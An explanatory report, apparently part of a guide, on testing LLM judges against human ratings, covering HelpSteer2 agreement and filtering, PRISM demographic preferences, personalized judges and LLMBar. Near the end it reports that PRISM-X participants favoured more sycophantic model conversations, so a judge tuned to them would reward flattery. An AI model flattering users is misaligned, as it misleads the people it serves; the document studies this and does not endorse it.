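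Annotators hardly separated correctness from helpfulness. In the original HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explained 73.0 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7 per cent (a correlation of 0.8525), so the other three added almost nothing. In HelpSteer2 the correlation is 0.943. The definitions overlap, since correctness includes completeness and whether the answer did the task. The same person also gave both ratings, so a good overall impression may have raised the correctness rating. The correctness ratings are therefore not an independent check of the facts.

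### Quadratic weighted kappa

When people gave a rating of 4, plain kappa treats a judge's rating of 3 as no better than a 0. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a four-point error counts as 1, a three-point error as 9/16, a two-point error as 4/16, and a one-point error as 1/16. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of automated marking, found that quadratic weighted kappa was the most common measure in the studies it covered.

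The formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same answer. $D_e$ is the average squared difference that would arise by chance, if we paired each score from one rater with a random score from the other. It depends only on the raters' means ($\mu$) and standard deviations ($\sigma$). The division by 16 applies to both quantities and cancels out.

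Suppose people rate four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Each of the judge's scores is one point too high, so $D_o$ = 1. Each set of scores has a variance of 1.25 and the means differ by 1, so $D_e$ = 3.5 and the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Plain kappa is −0.23, because none of the judge's scores match the human ratings.

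Real judges show similar gaps between the measures. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 reached the study's top tier, which depends on kappa. The two versions of kappa can also differ widely on the same ratings. In *CARD* (2026), a study of personalized writing, a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 averaged a plain kappa of 0.38 and a weighted kappa of 0.62 with human ratings. A kappa for ratings is hard to interpret unless the study reports which version it used.

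Weighted kappa also depends on how much the ratings vary. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness ratings but only 0.65 for coherence ratings, because nearly all the answers were coherent (the mean was 3.64 out of 4). A judge that scored every answer one point too low would have a kappa of about 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence, ignoring answers that people had rated 0. Kappa is lower for coherence because a one-point error is larger relative to the spread of those ratings.

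This explains much of the low agreement among people on coherence, where they had fewer bad answers to agree about. In the final dataset, kappa between annotators is 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence. Given these figures and the standard deviations, the formula suggests that two annotators' scores differed by no more points on coherence than on helpfulness.

When nearly all the ratings are the same, kappa can fall almost to zero, as it did for two annotators in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) who agreed on 98 per cent of sentiment labels. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) therefore reports weighted kappa together with the share of scores within one point of each other. That share is too lenient on its own. A judge that always gave 4 for coherence would have a kappa of 0, but the mean and standard deviation of the coherence ratings imply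 that it would be within one point of people on at least 86 per cent of answers, if all ratings are whole numbers.

### Keeping the people who agree

Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa between HelpSteer2 annotators at three stages.

| Attribute | First annotations | After improvements | After final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
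| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Several things changed between the first two stages. The researchers clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. Scale AI, which managed the annotators, reviewed their work and removed annotations from people who often disagreed with others. If an answer had more than three annotators, only the ratings from the three who agreed most were used.

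In the final stage, the researchers dropped about 10 per cent of the samples, removing every prompt for which either answer's remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The filtering stages together removed about half of the annotations. The last filter used only the helpfulness ratings, which is one reason it did little for attributes other than helpfulness and correctness.

The table doesn't separate the effect of clearer guidelines from the effect of selection. The comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference give a better idea of how much selection can raise agreement. Their weighted kappa was 0.489 before any filtering. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, although no annotator had changed a verdict. Dropping another 22 per cent of pairs,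 on which the verdicts averaged about zero, raised it to 0.878.

Keeping only the annotators who agree most can produce high agreement even when their ratings are random. Suppose five people toss coins to decide between answers A and B. At least three always get the same result, so if we keep the three who agree most, their verdicts are unanimous every time and kappa is 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 is weaker because ratings have five levels and most answers had only three annotators. The average was 3.41 per answer, which implies that about one answer in five had five annotators.

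On those answers, though, choosing which ratings to keep can change the result. Suppose the first three annotators rate an answer 4, 3 and 1 for helpfulness. These ratings are more than two points apart, so two more people rate it and give 4 and 0. The rule keeps 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.7, while all five ratings average 2.4. The published rating leaves out the two people who thought the answer was poor, and the answer passes the final filter as one on which people agreed.

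Whether filtering the ratings removes noise or real disagreement probably depends on the attribute. Before filtering, agreement on correctness was 0.472, no better than on helpfulness. Since people who disagree about facts can't all be right, some annotators must have missed errors or misread the guidelines. Better training results also suggest that the filtered ratings are less noisy. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 per cent for one trained on the original HelpSteer. But the prompts and answers also differed between the two datasets, and a benchmark made of pairs with a known better answer can't test whether a model has learned where people reasonably differ.

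Some of the disagreement removed from the helpfulness ratings probably reflected real differences in preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Removing people who often disagree with others is also risky, because their agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless or have unusual taste.

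### What the filtering does to the human ceiling

A judge with a helpfulness kappa of 0.65 would seem well below people if the ceiling is 0.791, but better than people if it is 0.465. Neither comparison is fair. The higher figure comes from annotations that the researchers selected partly for their agreement, while the judge's scores were not selected this way. The lower figure includes people who worked with unclear guidelines.

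As with the MT-Bench votes, a judge can agree with the human ratings more closely than two people agree with each other. Here the judge is compared with an average of several ratings. If two annotators correlate at 0.79 and their errors are independent, a judge that always found the true rating would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of three. However, the selection makes it doubtful that the errors are independent.

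To get a fairer ceiling, an analyst could ask a few people who had no part in the original work to rate a couple of hundred of the same answers, then compare their ratings with the published ones in the same way as the judge's. This comparison would still cover only answers that passed the filter. A judge's large errors on these answers are harder to blame on human disagreement, so HelpSteer2 is useful for finding a judge's mistakes but less useful for estimating how often a judge will match an ordinary user.

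Each attribute also needs its own ceiling for judge performance, based on how closely human raters agree with one another. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared several judges with human ratings and found higher correlations for the qualities on which people agreed more. A judge that does worse on coherence than on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 may be reflecting lower agreement among the annotators on coherence.

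### What the annotators cared about

If annotators had rewarded long answers, a judge that did the same would score well against their ratings. The correlations in HelpSteer2 suggest that they mostly didn't. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.060 with rated verbosity and 0.085 with the number of characters in the answer, down from 0.256 and 0.195 in the original dataset. But these correlations are calculated across answers to different prompts, so they don't show whether the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to be rated more helpful. A correlation near zero can also mean that some answers lost points for being too long and others for being too short.

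The written reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference suggest that length mattered. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B, classify one reason for each of 6,618 pairs. It classified 23.6 per cent of the reasons as discussing verbosity or succinctness, compared with 77.5 per cent for helpfulness and 61.4 per cent for correctness. Only 5.9 per cent mentioned style, and 1.4 per cent mentioned what the researchers call sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs.

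The researchers take the last two figures as a sign that the guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. This reading may be too generous. "Style" here covers qualities such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, but not layout or good writing. The classifier labelled 38.0 per cent of reasons as being about how well written the answers were, and 13.5 per cent as being about how well structured they were. Annotators may also leave out influences that they don't notice or that the guidelines discourage. The researchers report no human check of the classifier, which is itself an LLM judge.

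The guidelines also limit what the comparisons can show about ordinary preferences. They required annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Chatbot Arena voters had no such rules. A judge may therefore agree well with one group and less well with the other.

### Finding out why a judge disagrees

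Suppose two judges both rate helpfulness half a point too high on average. The first scores correctness accurately and overrates helpfulness mostly on answers that people rated 3 or 4 for verbosity, so it probably rewards length. The second overrates helpfulness mainly on answers that people found incorrect, and it rates their correctness too high as well, so it is missing errors. Adjusting for length might help the first judge, but the second needs a reference answer or a stronger model.

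A weak judge can miss errors because it can't solve the problem itself. The usual judge for MT-Bench was an older version of GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues found that 13 of its 30 reference answers to the benchmark's coding, maths and reasoning questions were wrong.

More recent judges also do better on some attributes than on others. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters graded a chatbot's answers to students from 0 to 2. For groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved documents supported the answer, the averages were close, at 1.67 for the judge and 1.63 for people. For correctness, they were 1.44 and 1.24. Linearly weighted kappa, which weights disagreements in proportion to their size, was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness. The judge's higher average explains part of the low kappa for correctness, but a difference of 0.2 points is too small to explain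 most of it, so GPT-5.4 and the raters must have disagreed about which answers were correct.

An overall figure hides such differences. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority verdict of three judges on responses to users with signs of psychosis. That verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help down to 0.34 for "embellishes". A developer who relied on these judges to catch embellishment would miss or misidentify many cases.

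Separate scores are only useful if each one reflects its own attribute. When a judge gives all five ratings in one reply, a general impression of the response may affect every score, as seems to have happened with the human annotators. Asking for each attribute in a separate query is a simple way to test this.

### Running a check

1. Choose answers that the judge has not trained on, as far as its developer's documents show. HelpSteer2 sets aside 5 per cent of its data for validation, which is about 530 prompts with two answers each.

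2. Give the judge the definitions that the annotators had. The prompt in *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-made judgements, asks for a rationale and a score from 0 to 4 on each HelpSteer2 attribute. It names the attributes but doesn't define them, so a judge could easily take a 4 for verbosity as praise.

3. Show the judge what the annotators saw. About 29 per cent of the prompts include earlier turns of a conversation, and annotators rated only the last reply. They also rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep their scores consistent. A judge that sees one answer at a time has a slightly different task.

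4. For each attribute, compare the judge's mean and standard deviation with people's. Then calculate the rank correlation, the weighted kappa and the share of scores within one point. A high rank correlation with a low kappa often means that the judge uses the scale differently, which a small set of human labels can correct. If both are low, it is ordering the answers differently, unless people's ratings barely vary.

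5. Estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompts. Sampling single answers would make the margin look too small, because the two answers to a prompt are not independent.

6. Look at the judge's largest errors, and check whether they are concentrated among long, complex or incorrect answers.

The comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference are a better test of a judge's choices between two answers than winners inferred from the ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. An analyst who counted all equally rated pairs as ties would mark a judge wrong even when it chose the answer annotators preferred.

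The reward models that Nvidia trained to predict the five ratings give scores on roughly the same scale as people, so weighted kappa makes sense for them. Most other reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no fixed range. One of Nvidia's Bradley-Terry models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. For such a model, an analyst can only check which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

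### Models that trained on the test

HelpSteer was made to train reward models, which is the main problem with using it to test them. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on HelpSteer2 with its added preferences. Wang and colleagues note that two other training collections, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, include HelpSteer2. A reward model with no obvious connection to Nvidia may therefore have learned from the same ratings.

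LLM judges can have the same problem. HelpSteer3-Preference also trained judges that write a critique before giving a score, and used its reward models to train chatbots, which someone might later use as judges. The datasets are public and have a permissive licence, so developers may have trained other language models on them too.

The validation data only partly solve this. A model trained on the other 95 per cent wasn't trained on those answers, but it has learned how the same annotators rate under the same guidelines. Its score shows how well it predicts these annotators' ratings, and it may predict other people's less well.

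Wang and colleagues suspect a similar effect in RewardBench, where GPT-4 supplied some of the labels. A rival reward model trained partly on GPT-4's verdicts beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on three sets of pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, but led by at most 2.2 points on three sets that people had labelled.

HelpSteer3-Preference is a partly independent test for a judge trained only on HelpSteer2. The researchers took its general and science prompts from a different source to avoid overlap. But its guidelines build on the earlier ones, and Scale AI managed the annotators for every part except the multilingual one, which the company Translated handled. Translated's annotators gave slight preferences more often and strong ones less often than Scale AI's. If a judge trained on ratings from Scale AI's annotators did worse on the multilingual part, the cause could be the languages, the easier prompts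 or the annotators' different habits.

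## PRISM ratings: which people a judge agrees with

HelpSteer2 removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. PRISM is a dataset for studying such disagreement. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so an analyst can check whether a judge that agrees with people on average also agrees with, say, older women or people born in Africa. This check matters most for questions about values, such as abortion or immigration, and PRISM has many of these.

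### Six conversations and a slider

In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They first completed a survey about themselves, including their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education, and described their values and how they thought a language model should behave.

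Each participant was then asked to have six conversations. Two could be about anything (unguided), two were about something important to the participant (values-guided), and two were about something on which people in their community or country disagree (controversy-guided). The participant wrote the first message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, but participants never saw the number, so they couldn't anchor later ratings on it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two responses at each later turn for the participant to rate.

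PRISM's participants were given no guidelines on what makes a response good, whereas HelpSteer's annotators had a list of priorities. A PRISM rating can therefore reflect anything the participant cares about. In the survey, participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100). They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

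Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not confound the ratings. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since responses with more characters still tended to score higher.

### Rankings depend on who is asked

In their second case study, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people prefer different models. They used the opening turns of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, balanced across the three conversation types. They treated each pair of responses as a contest between two models, with a tie threshold of 5 points. They then used a random walk between the models, which moves more often towards those that win their contests. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

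With samples of only 100 people, the top ten models had roughly similar chances of coming first. Rankings also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

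Some of these regional differences are probably noise. Each region supplied only a fraction of the participants, and when several models have similar scores, a small change can move one of them several places. People also chose their own topics, so a model may rank lower in one region because people there asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues partly address this by looking at groups of nearly identical prompts. One group, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People's preferences differed even within these groups.

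Applying the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena votes gave a different order. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while some open models, including Zephyr 7B, did better. The researchers suggest that differences in participants, topics and incentives may all have contributed. In PRISM, numbered lists and closing questions were associated with higher scores. Refusals were associated with lower scores, as were, less strongly, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, the features they tested explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. A judge that agrees well with Arena voters may therefore agree less well with PRISM participants, and the reasons are mostly unknown.

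### When one group chooses for another

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when a sample of people chooses one model for everyone. They drew samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US participants, and samples of 100 that were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each sample chose the model it rated highest on average. They then measured how well this model suited the whole US sample and three groups within it: people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45. They used two measures of welfare: a group's average rating of the model, and the probability that a group member rated the model highest in the opening turn. They repeated the exercise for the UK.

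Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Samples from a single group tended to choose models that were worse for people outside that group. All-male samples, for example, chose models that were worse for the US population than those chosen by mixed samples of the same size.

All-white samples seemed to choose better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but their choices left people who were not white worse off. A likely reason is that white participants were the majority, so an all-white sample gave a less noisy estimate of what the majority liked. An analyst who picks the judge with the highest average agreement could likewise end up with one that agrees less with people outside the majority.

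Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four responses, compared with 25 per cent under random choice. If its three rivals were evenly matched with each other, the Bradley-Terry model implies that it would win about 71 per cent of pairwise comparisons. A judge that always preferred it would still contradict a large minority of participants.

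### Turning slider scores into a test

Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate LLM judges to a wider range of people, but warn that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings. Suppose Ana rates four responses 88, 85, 70 and 52, while Ben rates four responses to his own prompt 48, 46, 30 and 11. Ben may have seen worse responses, or he may just use the lower part of the scale. The reason doesn't matter if we compare only the responses within each person's turn. If scores within a 5-point margin count as ties, Ana and Ben each have one tie and five clear preferences among their six pairs.

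A wider margin removes more accidental differences, but it also removes close cases, which tends to raise agreement. An analyst should therefore report the margin and how many pairs it removed. If the analyst leaves out human ties, the judge should not be allowed to declare ties either.

Opening turns are the most useful for this test because their responses come from different models. At later turns, both responses come from the same model, and their scores are usually closer. Resampling whole participants gives a more reliable margin of error than resampling individual pairs, because one person can supply up to 36 opening-turn pairs in six conversations.

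Reports should then give agreement by group as well as overall. Suppose 70 per cent of raters belong to a group in which 80 per cent prefer answer X to answer Y, and the other 30 per cent belong to a group in which only 30 per cent prefer X.

| Group | Share of raters | Agreement if judge picks X | Agreement if judge picks Y | Agreement if judge knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
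| Second | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 65% | 35% | 77% |

A judge that picks X agrees with 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65 per cent of raters. This is the highest agreement possible with one verdict for everyone, but the judge still disagrees with most of the second group. A judge given each rater's group could reach 77 per cent. The "right" answer also depends on the sample. Even if nobody changed their mind, most raters would prefer Y if the first group made up less than 40 per cent of the sample.

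A low agreement rate with one group doesn't prove bias, because the group's members may disagree with one another. The highest possible rate for the second group here is 70 per cent. PRISM doesn't give this maximum directly, because only one person rates each conversation, as on Chatbot Arena. One workaround is to train a reward model on ratings from some of a group's members and test it on the others' ratings. If it predicts their choices better than the judge does, the group's members share preferences that the judge doesn't capture.

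Small groups also give imprecise results. With agreement around 65 per cent, establishing a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 700 independent pairs from each. Splitting the results by conversation type makes the samples even smaller, but it helps explain a difference. A difference that appears only in controversy-guided conversations is more likely to reflect values than one that also appears when people ask for recipes.

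### Giving the judge a profile

When people disagree, a judge might do better if it knew whose preference it had to predict. Dong, Hu and Collier tested this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) by giving a judge a PRISM participant's profile and two responses, and asking which one the participant preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time, with Llama 3 70B and Command R+ close behind and GPT-3.5 at 65.6 per cent.

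But most of GPT-4's success seems to have had little to do with the profiles. It was right in about 73 per cent of cases whether it had the full profile or knew only the participant's religion. Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between many of the responses, which made the preferred one obvious whoever was rating. Command R+ benefited more from the full profile. Its accuracy fell from 72 to 67 per cent when it knew only the participant's religion.

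The researchers also asked the judges how certain they were. GPT-4 was right in 90.8 per cent of the 120 cases where it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, and in 70.3 per cent of the other 871. Stated certainty can therefore help identify reliable verdicts, but the high-certainty cases were only 12 per cent of the total, and in most of them one response may have been plainly better.

People also find it hard to predict someone's opinions from their profile. Dong and colleagues asked crowd workers to do this on OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to US opinion surveys. The majority vote of three workers was right 63.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time. A profile that lists someone's education, ethnicity and location leaves out much of what determines their opinions.

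Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used PRISM's ratings to form pairs of responses scored by the same person in the same turn, and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 per cent. They then kept only prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

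The SynthesizeMe method has a language model guess why a person made each of their earlier choices. It keeps the explanations that help predict the person's other choices and uses them to write a description of the person. It can also give the judge examples of the person's past choices. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on the PRISM pairs.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the person | 54.4% |
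| Judge with demographic details | 53.9% |
| Judge with notes from earlier conversations | 54.2% |
| Judge with examples of the person's choices | 57.8% |
| Reward model trained on pooled ratings | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with SynthesizeMe descriptions | 64.0% |

Demographic details didn't help this judge, but examples of past choices improved its accuracy by about three points. The details did help the smallest model that Ryan and colleagues tested, by a similar amount, but its accuracy was still only 55 per cent. Reward models trained on many people's ratings did best, and adding personal descriptions made no clear difference to their results.

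The filter is one reason the judges did so badly. When five judges split three to two on a pair, their average accuracy is either 60 or 40 per cent, so judges like these will score close to chance on such pairs. The reward models also trained on ratings from the same study, and may have learned what PRISM participants like about short responses from 2023 models. The results show that knowing the rater's demographics is of little use when other judges disagree about a pair, but not that an ordinary judge predicts people's preferences only slightly better than a coin toss.

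### Which groups do judges resemble?

These headline figures combine all participants. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with separate demographic groups in PRISM. Elle converted each model's scores for the available answers into probabilities and measured how closely they matched the shares of people who chose each answer. For PRISM participants as a whole, the models' match scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores depended more on the model than on the demographic group.

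As with calibration in the narrow sense, a good match doesn't mean a reward model can predict anyone's choice. The reward models are also old, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

In more recent work with other datasets, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026, *LLM-as-a-Demographic*) had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. With no profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated people. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

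Profiles didn't reliably correct this. Among models trained to follow instructions, asking for the view of a Black annotator made the ratings less like those of Black annotators, especially for offensiveness. Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. For women, the real difference was only 0.003, but the profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group. Models without instruction training matched every group better on average when given profiles, though they started from a worse match.

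Different studies find models closest to different groups. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that models' views on what is legally reasonable are closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people. This matches Occhipinti and colleagues' findings on race and education but not on gender. In Elle's tests on OpinionQA, the reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The studies use different tasks, models and measures, so a developer would have to check the groups that matter for the intended use.

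*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a judge to label the values expressed in responses instead of predicting preferences. On 120 hand-labelled PRISM comparisons, the judge was right 85.8 per cent of the time about whether answers were secular or traditional, and 78.3 per cent of the time about whether they emphasized self-expression or survival. With such labels, an analyst could investigate why a group disagrees with a judge, for example by checking whether the group tends to prefer more traditional answers.

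### Real and simulated participants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. In each of four conversations, they compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after training on all PRISM participants' preferences. The third was trained on the same data but also learned a short code for each participant, which adapted it to that person. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

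On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model, and the personalized model 5.8 points higher than the ordinary model. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points lower than the ordinary model, largely because its responses were shorter. Most of the personalized model's gain therefore came from training on many people's preferences rather than from adapting to the individual.

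The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it each person's demographics and statements about their values and how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. For comparison, the researchers checked how well participants' own ratings predicted their rankings of the same four conversations.

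| Source of the prediction | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Favourite correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the models' overall scores from real people, but these are based on only four models. The version that read people's conversations reversed the top two models, which real participants had scored almost equally. GPT-4o seems usable for finding large differences between models, but not for predicting what one person will prefer.

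The simulated users also conversed differently from the real ones. They rarely raised subjects such as abortion, flattered the models more, and varied less from one user to another. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple method with a model that is no longer current, so better simulations may be possible. Even a perfect simulation would be limited by the inconsistency shown in the first row of the table, where people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations gave different favourites almost a third of the time.

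### Is there one human standard?

One view is that disagreement between raters is mostly error. People misread answers, get tired or move a slider carelessly, so averaging many ratings brings us closer to what people in general prefer. PRISM-X gives this view some support. Participants were not fully consistent with themselves, and a model trained on pooled preferences did almost as well as one adapted to each person. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on contradictory preferences might make the model worse for individuals, but they found no such effect.

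The other view is that a judge should also measure disagreement. Occhipinti and colleagues argue that subjective questions have no single correct label, and that a judge can match the average while differing from every group. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. Both groups averaged 2.5, but all the men chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Eight people are too few to show that men and women differ, but the average describes these men's ratings better than the women's.

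More data can partly settle the dispute. Having more people rate an answer reduces errors but not real differences between groups. In the X and Y example, 70 per cent of the second group would still prefer Y even with a million more raters. People's stated preferences also seem fairly stable. When PRISM-X participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent said it still reflected their views. But these statements are an imperfect guide to how people rate responses. In the original study, what people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

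The small advantage of personalization is weaker evidence for a common standard than it first appears. Each person supplied only about six conversations, which may be too few to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people who returned to the same topics may have received partly personalized answers from the pooled model, because it had learned what people who ask about those topics tend to like.

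For questions with a correct answer, it is reasonable to treat most disagreement as error. For questions about abortion or religion, evaluators should report agreement rates for the groups concerned alongside the overall rate. Where labels are scarce, methods that calibrate a judge across many groups at once can help. People still have to decide how much each group should count, because no method can determine that. A company that weights groups by their share of users will sometimes choose a different judge than a company that tries to avoid serving any group badly.

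Both views treat people's ratings as the standard, but that standard is also questionable. In PRISM-X, participants gave higher ratings to conversations where the model was more sycophantic, even after the researchers controlled for length. GPT-5.4 assigned the sycophancy scores, so this finding also depends on an LLM judge. If the finding is correct, a judge that agreed more with these participants would also favor sycophancy more.

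### The limits of the sample

PRISM covers more of the world than most preference datasets, but all its participants spoke English and worked through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The UK and US samples, which roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, make up about 600 of the 1,500 participants. Results for "Africa" or "Asia" describe English-speaking online workers from a few countries.

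The models in PRISM are from 2023 and their answers are very short. A judge that agrees with people on 50-word responses from Zephyr 7B may not agree with them on long answers from current models. The ratings have also been public since 2024, so newer judges may have trained on them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. It also reports that responses from Llama 3.3 70B overwhelmingly emphasized self-expression, and that including them among the options made people appear to prefer that value more. If all the available answers express similar values, even a perfectly representative group of raters can't show that it would have preferred an answer with different values.

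## RewardBench and its successors: testing judges on pairs with a known better answer

Human votes are an unreliable way to test judges on questions that people often get wrong. Someone comparing two long proofs may vote for the clearer one without noticing an error in it, and a judge that picks the other proof because of that error is then marked wrong. RewardBench, LLMBar and JudgeBench reduce this problem by using pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other answer. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer. A judge can score well on these pairs without agreeing with people on most other comparisons.

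### When judges accept wrong answers

Judges also miss errors. In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 failed 14 of 20 trials. It failed 6 when told to reason step by step and 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference itself before it saw the two answers, so it could solve some problems that it couldn't grade.

Larger tests of later models show a similar effect. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and another has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude 3.5 picked the correct solution to competition maths problems 63 per cent of the time with a prompt from AlpacaEval, an automatic test for chatbots, and 86 per cent of the time with one from Arena-Hard, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. The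 same change of prompt raised its agreement with Arena voters only from 65 to 67 per cent. The prompts may differ in other ways too, but a developer who tested them only on human votes would have thought them almost equally good.

*JudgeBench* proposes that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so "Barcelona" is the better answer despite being wrong. This order suits exam questions well. It is less convincing when one answer has a trivial error and the other is correct but unreadable.

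### LLMBar: a polished answer to the wrong question

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested whether judges notice when a well-written answer doesn't do what the user asked. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs. They took 100 from existing preference data, after removing or editing pairs in which neither answer was objectively better, and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

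The largest group of misleading pairs, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each instruction, the researchers searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that still asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The second answer usually reads better but is off-topic for the original instruction. In another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 more, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a bad answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. They wrote the last 46 pairs themselves.

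They then showed the candidate pairs to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and dropped each pair on which most of the eight verdicts were right. This filtering made it likely that ChatGPT would score below chance on the remaining pairs, as it later did. Llama 2 and Falcon, which were not used in the filtering, also scored below chance, which is better evidence that judges of the time tended to choose the more polished answer.

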